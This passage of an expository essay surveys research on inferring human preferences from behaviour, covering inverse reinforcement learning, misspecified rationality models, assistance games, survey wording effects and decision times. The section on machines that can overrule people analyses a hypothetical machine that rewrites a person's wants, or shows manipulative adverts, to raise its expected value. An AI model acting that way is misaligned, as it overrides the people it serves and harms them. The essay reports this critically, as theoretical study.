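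The entry for Boltzmann rationality and the best policies gives "roughly rational" an exact meaning, which is that in every situation the person takes the best action more often than any other. Their errors don't have to be random or of the right size. Someone who prefers apples and takes them 51% of the time meets this condition, but the habitual donut eater, who prefers apples and takes donuts 70% of the time, doesn't. Procrastinators and reluctant smokers also fail to meet it, while drivers on familiar roads probably meet it most of the time, which would help to explain why IRL works for route planning.

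Even for people who meet that condition, all three models need the right discount factor and the right account of where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can cause an error of about 0.5 on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate had written in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly correct results. The theorem covers every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and every environment where actions make some difference. A similar theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead.

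A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an assistant to pick the worse option. Suppose a person can choose between a concert this month, worth 90, and a trip next month, worth 101. With a monthly discount factor of 0.89, the person values the trip at 89.9 and picks the concert. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 concludes that the trip is worth at most 100. An assistant that plans with 0.90 will then book the concert, although the trip is really worth 90.9 at that factor. The loss of 0.9 is only about 1% of either option's value, but it is the entire difference between the best choice and the worst. The theorem relies on reward functions in which large amounts nearly cancel like this, and it doesn't show how common they are.

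Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards is safe against small errors in the observed policy. With beta = 1, someone who prefers donuts by 0.02 takes them 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers apples by 0.02 takes donuts 49.5% of the time. A thousand choices can't reliably tell these two people apart. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, since rewards of 5.02 and 5.00 lead to the same choices as 0.02 and 0.

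This result seems to contradict the encouraging theorem of Hong and colleagues because the two papers measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the rewards, so mistaking +0.02 for −0.02 counts as a tiny error. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large for two reward functions that rank everything in the same order and small for two that rank everything in opposite orders. They add that behaviour seldom has a single best-fitting reward function. For an assistant ordering one snack, the distance seems the better guide, because a wrong choice leaves the person only 0.02 worse off. But an observer who doesn't know beta can't tell a weak preference from a strong one, and so can't know which mistakes do little harm.

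One possible remedy is to restrict the rewards the observer considers. For example, if only a single step in the environment carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But if the person's actual rewards don't fit the restriction, the restriction becomes another misspecification.

### Hedging between the rewards that fit

Most methods choose one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour and act as if it were true. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping all of them and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose an observer of the donut eater considers only the Boltzmann model with beta = 1 and the habit model, so the donut is worth either 0.85 more than the apple or 0.41 less. Always ordering donuts risks a loss of 0.41 per snack, and always ordering apples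 risks 0.85. Ordering donuts about two days in three limits the average loss to about 0.28 in either case.

The observer can also use the smallest achievable worst-case loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the purpose. If this loss is too high, the observer should collect more evidence before acting.

The guarantee requires the true reward function to be in the set, and the observer's model of the person determines the set. An observer who considers only beta = 1 has one reward function and nothing to hedge against. One who allows every possible planner has to consider every reward function, and faces the worst-case regret that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Hedging covers only the ambiguity that the observer knows about, so it doesn't protect against a bias missing from the model.

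### A separate beta for each answer

Developers of language models face a version of this problem in RLHF, where people's judgements of answers may be biased. The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026) gives each judgement its own beta. A second language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice, and the method then sets

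beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D))),

with k = 30 and t = 0.4 in the main experiment. A judgement with D = 0.3 gets a beta of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The training then largely ignores the second judgement, though it doesn't reverse it.

Suppose four people compare a sound answer with a biased one, and three prefer the biased one. If beta is 1 for all four, the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If beta is 0.05 for those three and 0.95 for the fourth, the best fit puts the sound answer ahead by about 2.5.

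The researchers tested the method on questions about 29 cognitive biases. They simulated the human judgements, labelling the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. The table shows how often the trained model then gave the sound answer.

| Biased labels for each sound one | Beta fixed at 1 | Separate beta for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

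Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Fixing beta at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 worked no better than fixing it at 1. This agrees with the theory, because using the same beta for everyone changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order.

The improvement depended on how well the judging model detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its judgments were systematically reversed. The method's information about mistakes therefore came from the judge and these labels, not from the simulated preferences. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people explicitly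 said risks paternalism.

### When a machine can overrule or influence people

If an assistant only suggests the wrong snack, the person can refuse it. They lose this protection if the machine can overrule them. *Should robots be obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli and colleagues, argues that a robot that best serves human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the paper and draw what they call the darker conclusion, that such a robot would take control away from the person.

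In their model, a machine can leave a person alone or turn them into a perfect maximiser of a new reward function that the machine chooses. The machine is almost certain of the person's true rewards, but assigns a small probability to a "twisted" version in which the person's wants stay the same if the machine leaves them alone, but become the new rewards if it intervenes.

Suppose the best life available to a rational person is worth 6 by their true rewards. The machine could instead make them want to press a button all day, which would be worth 10 by the new rewards and 5.98 by the true ones. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the new rewards being the true ones, intervening has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 5.98 = 6.02, which is more than 6. So the machine intervenes, although it assigns a 99% probability to this making the person worse off.

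If a person is irrational, the machine can always gain without the twisted version, by making them pursue their existing rewards perfectly. If it has inferred those rewards wrongly, this leaves the person worse off. The habitual donut eater loses an average of 0.28 per snack by taking too many donuts. A machine that assumes beta = 1 will infer that they prefer donuts, and if it makes them choose donuts every time, the loss rises to 0.41. The record will then contain only donuts, which seems to confirm the machine's mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a milder version that may already happen, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products.

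Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. This distinguishes informative adverts from manipulative ones only if the machine already has the right decomposition. If the decomposition treats people as always rational, whatever they do after the manipulation counts as what they want. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their reward function too. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

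Some decisions need less confidence than others about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. They would expect an assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they don't consider this paternalistic. If the assistant is wrong and Bob does value smoking, he can still buy his own. Confiscating his cigarettes would need much stronger evidence that he doesn't value smoking.

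### What a test on real people would need

Most of these experiments used simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, asking volunteers what they want may be an unreliable way to check the inferred rewards. Biases may affect the volunteers' answers too, and researchers who misunderstood those biases would never discover the mistake.

Assigning people their goals avoids this difficulty. Each participant could receive a secret list of payments for different outcomes and keep whatever they earned. Some tasks would be easy, while others would offer tempting early payments or misleading odds. Three observers would then estimate each list. The first would infer it from the participant's behaviour by assuming Boltzmann rationality, the second would also include the likely biases without knowing their strength, and the third would ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. If the first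 did worse than the third for many participants, assuming Boltzmann rationality would not be good enough for such tasks. If it did about as well as the second, modelling the biases would hardly be worth the effort. The landing game that Hong and colleagues used is close to this design, but they didn't compare rival models of the players' biases.

An experiment like this would settle the question only for assigned goals. Small payments are unlikely to tempt people the way cigarettes do, and the disputed cases mostly concern wants that no experimenter assigned. For those, researchers would first have to agree on a standard. They could use what people choose after long reflection, which Steinhardt and Evans mention as a common proposal, or how people judge an assistant's decisions a year later. Both standards are normative assumptions, and an assistant that had changed what people want would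 score well on the second.

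## Whether more behaviour or direct questions remove the ambiguity

An observer who can't tell which of several preferences explains a person's behaviour can gather more evidence before acting. They can watch the person in new surroundings, ask questions, or let the person teach them. Each method removes some of the ambiguity but requires an assumption about how the person decides.

### Watching someone in many environments

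No observer could have told the park lover from the walk lover until the council closed the park and the two began to behave differently. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) have the observer make such changes deliberately. The observer chooses where each action leads, watches an optimal agent in that environment, and then designs the next environment. They assume that rewards depend only on the situation.

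Some ambiguity survives any experiment. The observer can never learn the scale of the rewards or an added constant, but Amin and Singh consider these a harmless choice of units. Other wrong rewards fit only the environments tried so far, and a new environment can rule them out. If the observer can arrange any environment at all, the procedure has two stages:

1. Put the situations in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other one. An optimal agent ends up in the better of the two, so half of the candidates for the best situation drop out. Repeat until one is left, and find the worst situation in the same way.
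2. Call the worst situation 0 and the best 1. In every other situation, let the agent choose between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best situation with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the agent stays, its reward there is at least p. If it gambles, its reward is at most p. Each round halves the remaining range.

With 16 situations, it takes four rounds to find the best, four to find the worst, and seven more to determine all the other rewards to within 0.01, for a total of 15. With a million situations, the total rises to only about 47.

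Amin and Singh call this much control over an agent's surroundings unrealistic. In a more modest test, the observer could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze in which rewards ranged from 0 to 10. The best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one reward by more than 5 on average. The observer did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

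All of this assumes that the agent is optimal in every environment. If it always seeks the lowest reward instead, it moves to the worse situation of each pair in the first stage. The observer then mistakes the worst situation for the best, and the second stage gives 1 − R for every reward R. The observer cannot detect this reversal by testing the agent in more environments.

A milder bias also makes the procedure give the wrong answer. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 to someone on this scale, but they treat a probability p in a gamble as if it were p². They accept the gamble only if p² is above 0.5, which means p is above about 0.71, so the observer records a reward of 0.71. More rounds only make this wrong estimate more precise. Other gambles might show that the person doesn't fit the rational model, but the observer would still need a model of how the person weighs probabilities to recover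 the true value of 0.5.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers all such cases, since a person's behaviour in a thousand environments is still just one policy.

### Predicting choices under new conditions

An observer can know an agent's goal and planner and still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study AI systems that choose the best action according to their own model of cause and effect. The same mathematics would apply to a person who decided that way.

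In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. Now every patient will also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in five patients already have that level, and nobody has seen how the rest would respond to either treatment at that level.

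| Treatment | Helped, of the two patients already at that level | Possible total, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 to 5 |

B might therefore help four more patients than A, or two fewer. The AI's decision will depend on what it believes about the other three, which its present decisions don't reveal. Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the system in several environments narrows such ranges. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

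Their observer can also see how well each decision serves the agent's goal. If the agent pursues something else, and the observer can assume nothing about how that goal relates to the measured outcome, the range again becomes as wide as possible. An observer of human behaviour is closer to this position, since they can see that someone ate a donut but not how much the person valued it.

### Asking people what they want

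Answers to direct questions are also ambiguous, because answering is an action too. The planner that turns preferences into answers includes embarrassment, haste and guesses about what the questioner hopes to hear.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the donut eater loves donuts or eats them out of habit, and the person says they would rather have apples. If 90% of people with the habit would say this but only 10% of donut lovers would, the observer can be 90% sure of the habit. If 60% of donut lovers would also say it, because apples sound healthier, the observer can be only 60% sure. The answer adds evidence that the canteen record didn't contain, but the observer needs a model of how people answer to decide how much weight to give it.

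Survey answers can depend on how people are asked. Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues (2016), in *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, randomly gave 3,050 Norwegians one of four questionnaires. One question was whether the law should allow assisted dying for people with an incurable illness who are not close to death. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 3.03 when the survey began with less controversial cases and 3.47 when it began with more controversial ones, such as people who are tired of life.

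Wording made a larger difference. A short general statement received 2.84, which leans towards disagreement, while a description of a suffering patient received 3.67. The description also added facts, such as that doctors can't sufficiently relieve the suffering, so respondents may partly have been judging a different case. Added facts can't explain the effect of order, because the questions were the same in both orders.

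*Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* reports that in December 2008, 78% of Americans polled said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% when a question about President Bush's performance came first. According to Stark, in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, education doesn't seem to protect people from such effects. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no order effect when they asked 874 Germans about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, so an observer can't apply one standard correction to every answer.

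These surveys asked about politics and law, not about what people wanted for themselves. But *Abrupt peaks in perceived risk of occasional drug use* notes that order effects are especially noticeable for subjective matters, including preferences. As with the two prices for the mug, the difference between two answers doesn't show which is closer to what the person wants.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

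Carefully designed questions can still remove a particular ambiguity. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show how comparisons between short clips of behaviour can separate what a person wants from what they wrongly believe.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Clip A shows it taking one step to the left edge of a grid. Clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone who sees the left edge as a dead end will prefer B. Someone who thinks that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, beside the treasure, will prefer A. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

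score = rewards during the clip + V(the place where the clip ends),

where V is how much reward the person expects from then on, rightly or wrongly. With a cost of 1 per step and some invented values for V, the scores might be:

| What the person believes | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 2 = 1 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| The robot will reappear on the right | −1 + 8 = 7 | −2 + 6 = 4 |

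Both people have the same goal. An observer who assumed that both understood the grid would conclude that the second person wants the robot to be at the left edge. To avoid this mistake, the observer can show two clips that end on the same square. V is then the same for both clips and cancels, so the choice depends only on the rewards. If one clip is a step longer, both people will choose the shorter one 73% of the time under the Boltzmann rule with beta = 1. Once the observer knows the rewards, they can use clips with different endings to infer V.

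This improves on the method of Dandekar and colleagues, who must already know a person's beliefs to interpret their comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if rewards and expectations of this form fit all of a person's comparisons, the rewards rank whole futures in the same order as the person. Their proof relies on two axioms. A reward function must be able to represent the person's preferences about whole futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must also imagine the future in the same way for every clip, and believe that what happens in a clip has no lasting effect on that future.

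When choices are noisy, the method still requires the person to choose their preferred clip more than half the time. This excludes anyone who tends to choose what they like less, so the sign of the rewards again comes from an assumption. The method can also fail if people judge each move against the best move they think was available and are wrong about where moves lead.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through the walls. The observer recovered the same rewards from both. With three-step clips that ended on different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from clips that ended on the same square, especially when expectations about the future strongly influenced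 the choices.

Developers can instead try to make people fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the wording of the question about two clips. One version encouraged people to compare the rewards within the clips, and another to compare the regret of the decisions. When the observer used the matching model, answers to these questions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than answers to a neutral question did. This is encouraging for engineers, but it also shows that the inferred reward depends on the question's wording.

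### Choosing which questions to ask

People will answer only so many questions, so it helps to ask about whatever the observer knows least about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person, starting with ten demonstrations. People can't attend to everything at once, so a demonstrator may carefully avoid the laptop but forget about the distance to the person.

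The robot sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what the demonstrations suggest about features the person attended to, discards what they suggest about features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. It then asks the person to choose between two movements, selecting the pair for which the answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

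In simulations, this increased the true reward of the movements that the robot rated highest by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that started from the demonstrations as they were. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions in each task. Better starting assumptions and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about each improved the inferred rewards, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers told the participants what to aim for and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The test therefore shows that good questions help a robot learn assigned goals when it has already been told which features it has poor information about.

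If the robot asks people to think only about the distance to the person, their answers don't show how to weigh that distance against the distance to the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the scores of robots that told people which feature to focus on peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named.

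Targeted questions reduce uncertainty about how much each feature matters with fewer answers, but not uncertainty about the planner, because the robot still uses the Boltzmann rule to interpret every answer.

### Letting the person teach

People often behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. Someone who shows a robot how to make coffee might point out where the spare coffee is, which they wouldn't do if they only wanted a cup. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach the machine and the machine has a reason to learn.

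In one example, each paperclip is worth theta to the person and each staple is worth 1 − theta. The person makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose theta is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The machine then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
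| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 now by making one of each, but gains 4.10 later. A machine that assumes people act as if nobody were watching will infer from this choice that theta is exactly 0.5. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever theta is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the machine infers from the choice that theta is in that range.

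This replaces the assumption that the person acts as if they were alone with the assumption that they know what they want, know how the machine will interpret their actions, and choose those actions to inform it. Someone who makes two staples out of habit fits neither assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in reality nobody can program both players to follow one agreed strategy, and they leave how the players would coordinate to later work. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that their game takes place in a single environment, so the usual ambiguity about rewards remains.

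Assuming that someone is teaching can also be risky. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes that the person isn't teaching, it will give a probability of one third that the grass is allowed. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it will be certain that the grass is forbidden, which is badly wrong if the grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

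Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ be a person who acts normally and H₁ one who teaches, and let R₀ and R₁ be the machines that respond best to each. Writing U for the payoff that person and machine share,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The outer two inequalities hold because each machine is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle one holds if teaching does at least as well as acting normally when the machine is R₀. If so, mistaking a normal person for a teacher is at least as bad as the reverse mistake.

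Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who walked through a grid to earn points. Half earned only their own points, and half also earned points for what a learner gained from watching them. In both groups, a machine that assumed normal behaviour inferred the rewards at least as accurately as one that assumed teaching, although its lead among the teachers was not statistically significant. The model of teaching fitted only 70% of the teachers better than the model of normal behaviour did. Milli and Dragan also gave the machine that assumed teaching a model that predicted the teachers' actions much better, but its inferences didn't improve.

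There is still a good case for treating the problem as a game. People do teach, and a machine that ignores this may mistake an action meant as a demonstration for something the person wants to do. In that experiment, teachers often walked in loops over safe tiles, which nobody would do for their own benefit. The ranking above also shows that a machine can gain from people's teaching without assuming that they teach. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler machines that people find easier to teach. Developers can give people instructions and feedback to make their teaching more effective, but can't easily train away their habits or impatience. A machine that is unsure which reward to maximise also has a reason to ask before it acts, which a passive observer in ordinary IRL cannot do.

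*AssistanceZero* (2025) solves such games with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, whereas earlier studies used around ten or fewer reward parameters. It still assumes that the person's actions depend only on the situation and their reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets both players learn as they play and guarantees that, over time, they collect close to 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint strategy. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But the guarantee applies when the person follows the paper's learning algorithm, which is another assumption about the planner.

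### The principle of charity

Another proposal is to rely on what other people would conclude. Philosophers who studied radical interpretation proposed a rule for such judgements, the *principle of charity*. Davidson held that an interpreter must take the other person to be mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Without that much agreement, the interpreter couldn't work out what the person's beliefs were about, let alone which were mistaken. Lewis applied charity to desires as well, and held that we should credit people with the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their evidence and upbringing. He separately required that these beliefs and desires give people good reasons for what they do.

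Charity easily rules out the interpretation that someone who drinks tea every morning hates it. It helps less with someone who scrolls on their phone late at night. If they want to sleep, the want is sensible but the behaviour isn't, whereas wanting to scroll would explain the behaviour but is harder to see as a sensible want. Lewis's two requirements, that wants be sensible and that behaviour make sense given those wants, therefore favour different interpretations, and an interpreter has to decide which matters more. Both requirements are normative assumptions, and what counts as a sensible want depends on the interpreter's own standards.

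Those standards vary. The human judges in the café experiment split almost evenly over which place one walker preferred, and the 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found differences between American and Indian judges.

People also disagree about when a doctor should be allowed to act on someone's stated wish. In the Norwegian survey, average support for assisted dying in chronic illness was 3.60 among people without a religion and 2.85 among Christians, on opposite sides of the neutral point. The University of Mannheim's *New publication* reports that adding the word "freedom" to a question about speech against religion raised approval in the United States and in some, but not all, of ten other countries. Neither survey asked people to infer what someone else wanted, so both are indirect evidence. They suggest that judges in one country, answering one version of a question, may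 not represent everyone's views.

### Language models as judges

Language models learn from text in which people often explain one another's behaviour. An observer could therefore ask a model which preferences are plausible and which actions look like mistakes, instead of writing normative assumptions by hand.

Two studies from 2026 test parts of this idea. Merker and colleagues used a language model to decide which objects were irrelevant to the robot's task. A robot that used only these judgements, without trying to identify neglected features, learned faster than one using the standard method but more slowly than one using the full version. This was an easy case, because most people would agree that an apple on the table doesn't matter to someone carrying coffee.

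*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gave a language model the harder task of judging whether a bias had influenced someone's choice. The model's accuracy varied widely from one bias to another. The researchers had decided in advance which answers were biased, so the study tests whether a model can apply their standard and leaves open whether it could supply one that people share.

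A model's judgements may also reflect its developers' standards. Training a model to reason correctly may change what it counts as a mistake and make it slightly worse at predicting people.

To show that shared judgement is enough, researchers would need a test with people whose goals they know. They could extend the secret-payment experiment by asking judges from several countries, as well as language models, to identify each participant's goals and mistakes from the record of their actions. These answers would have to match the secret list more closely than those of an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, even in tasks where most people make the same error. If the judges agreed with one another but were wrong about the goals, their agreement would only reflect a shared bias.

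The judges would then have to consider people with goals of their own, such as the smoker who says they want to quit. An assistant could reasonably act on the judges' conclusions if they were the same across cultures and however the questions were worded and ordered, and if the people being judged accepted them after reflection. If the judges inferred the assigned goals well but disagreed about the smoker, an assistant could rely on shared judgement when carrying coffee, but not when deciding whether to take away someone's cigarettes.

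## Whether looking inside the decision process helps

Human judges and language models have to guess at the process behind a person's actions. Seeing that process would give an observer evidence that no record of behaviour contains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker.

### Two programs for one poker hand

Alice, a poker player, holds two kings. The cards on the table, which she shares with her opponent Bob, are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the two remaining tens would beat her, though he has been playing very confidently. She could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

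Alice may want Bob's money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two wants are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each:

- *Money:* estimate the chance of winning from Alice's cards and the table. If it is above 0.5, call. Otherwise fold.
- *Love:* estimate the chance of winning from Bob's manner. If it is below 0.5, call. Otherwise fold.

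Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can see that one aims to win and the other to lose. Folding would be just as ambiguous as calling, since a money-seeker who trusted Bob's manner and a love-seeker who trusted the cards would both fold.

Behaviour in other situations could also separate these two programs. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong mentions how Alice responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends and what she does after glimpsing his cards. He adds that an agent could want love and still act like the money-seeker in every situation. Such an agent would not seem human to us, but behaviour can't rule it out. The proof that behaviour is insufficient treats all agents with the same policy alike, so it doesn't apply to an observer who can also compare their code.

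### What the labels assume

This reading of the code relies on the words "chance of winning". The part that evaluates the cards is easy to interpret, because its output rises whenever Alice's hand improves. The part that interprets Bob's manner is harder. Suppose it outputs 0.1 when Bob looks confident. If 0.1 is her chance of winning, she expects to lose, and she calls because she wants to lose. But in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong points out that she may consider Bob a good bluffer, whose confidence suggests weak cards. The 0.1 could then be her chance of losing, and she would be calling to win. The code is the same in both cases, so reading it doesn't rule out the sign reversal that affects every method based on behaviour.

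One way to check the label is to watch the program learn. Suppose Bob plays confidently and then reveals a strong hand. For the next time Bob plays confidently, the program should lower the number if it is Alice's chance of winning and raise it if it is her chance of losing.

This test can mislead when an agent learns badly. Armstrong's example is Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues. Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice to "dolphin", but she picks "New York" because her program has a poor map of how Bob associates words. Each correction makes the map worse, so the program seems to be trying to lose if we judge it only by how it learns. Armstrong thinks we might still say that Alice is trying to win and failing, provided the map belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she deals with him. Whether we say she is trying to win then depends on how the map connects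 to the rest of her program and to the world.

### Three kinds of access

In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent.

| Access | What the observer knows | In the poker hand |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | what the agent does in every situation | Alice calls |
| White-box | the steps of the algorithm, without meaningful names | she calls if a certain number is below 0.5 |
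| Structured white-box | the steps, and what each part does | the number is her chance of winning |

A commenter compares white-box access to stepping through a program whose names have all been replaced with random strings. The observer can see that one module calls another, but not which module contains the preferences. Only structured white-box access, which includes the labels, reveals what the agent wants, because "preferences" is itself a label.

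Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong considers simplicity a very effective guide for choosing among them, but he argues that it doesn't help decide how to label an algorithm's parts. An observer might require that beliefs and preferences both respond to what the agent sees, and that both feed into a part that selects actions. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" still satisfies this requirement, and so does treating both as mere wires and calling everything else the action selector. That second labelling is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

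Armstrong proposes putting more content into the concepts of preference, belief and bias. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences should accompany personal crises. Each requirement excludes some labellings, but observers have to supply it themselves. He doesn't know whether a few requirements would be enough, or whether preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled in people that even many examples couldn't separate them.

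One commenter doubts that preferences have to be a part of the agent. Observers might instead infer them from many parts, none of which is a preference. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thinks they may turn out to be a natural interpretation.

Another commenter thinks that simplicity may help. When hockey teams switch ends for the second period, someone who describes them as wanting to score has to change only the direction of play. An AI looking for a short description of the game would therefore have a reason to separate wants from methods. Armstrong replies that the separation may be simple only for those who already have a human understanding of minds, and that researchers should test this. The hockey example is a good argument for separating the two, but like other appeals to simplicity, it doesn't settle whether the players want to score or want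 not to.

### What decision times reveal

We can't observe a person's decision process directly, but the time they take to decide gives some evidence about it. The leading model of this process in psychology is the *drift-diffusion model*. While someone compares a donut with an apple, they accumulate evidence for one or the other, with random fluctuations. On average, the total drifts towards the snack they value more, at a rate v equal to the difference in value. They take the donut if the total reaches a, and the apple if it reaches −a. A high a means that the person is cautious and waits for more evidence.

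Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use two consequences of the model:

P(donut) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × v)),

mean decision time = (a / v) × (share of donuts − share of apples).

The first line is the Boltzmann rule with beta = 2a. Caution also affects how long a decision takes, so an observer who records both choices and decision times can separate beta from the strength of the preference.

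| Person | Preference for the donut (v) | Caution (a) | Donuts | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.85 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.24 seconds |
| Slow | 0.42 | 1 | 70% | 0.94 seconds |
| Careful | 0.85 | 1 | 84% | 0.81 seconds |

The quick and slow people make the same choices, and match the donut eaters with beta = 1 and beta = 2 from the first example. For anyone who takes the donut 70% of the time, v = √(0.17 / mean time). The quick person decides four times as fast as the slow person, so their preference is twice as strong. Speed alone isn't enough to infer the strength of a preference, because the careful person likes donuts exactly as much as the quick person but takes more than three times as long.

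Decision times can also help detect a habit. In the basic model, donut choices and apple choices take equally long on average. For the donut eater with the habit, 50 of every 70 donut choices are habitual. If those take 0.2 seconds and all other choices take 1 second, donut choices take 0.43 seconds on average and apple choices take 1 second. An observer who noticed this gap could reasonably suspect a habit, although the person may instead start each decision leaning towards the donut. Economists have used response times in this way to distinguish instinctive choices from reasoned ones.

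Two ambiguities remain. Doubling v, a and the size of the random fluctuations changes neither the choices nor the times, so the model measures a preference only relative to the noise in the person's thinking. The model also assumes that evidence builds up towards the snack the person values more. If it built up towards the snack they valued less, the choices and times would look the same.

### Tests with recorded decisions

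In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) analyse an experiment in which 100 people repeatedly chose between some money today and $10 later. They fitted a model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model mispredicted 7.5% of these when fitted to choices alone and 6.3% when fitted to response times as well, a difference of about one error in 80 choices.

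Including response times in the model also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of the participants, making them look slightly more patient. The researchers consider these estimates more credible because the model predicts better, though better prediction is only weak evidence for that. Even a slight shift in the discount factor can affect an assistant's choice.

Li and colleagues expect response times to help most when preferences are strong. Online shoppers skip nearly every product they see, so their choices reveal little about which products they dislike most, but a faster skip suggests a stronger dislike. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to the participants in three existing datasets. They then simulated a system that had limited time to find each participant's favourite option. In all three datasets, the system made fewer errors when it used decision times.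 The simulated participants followed the model exactly, so the result shows how useful the times are if the model is right.

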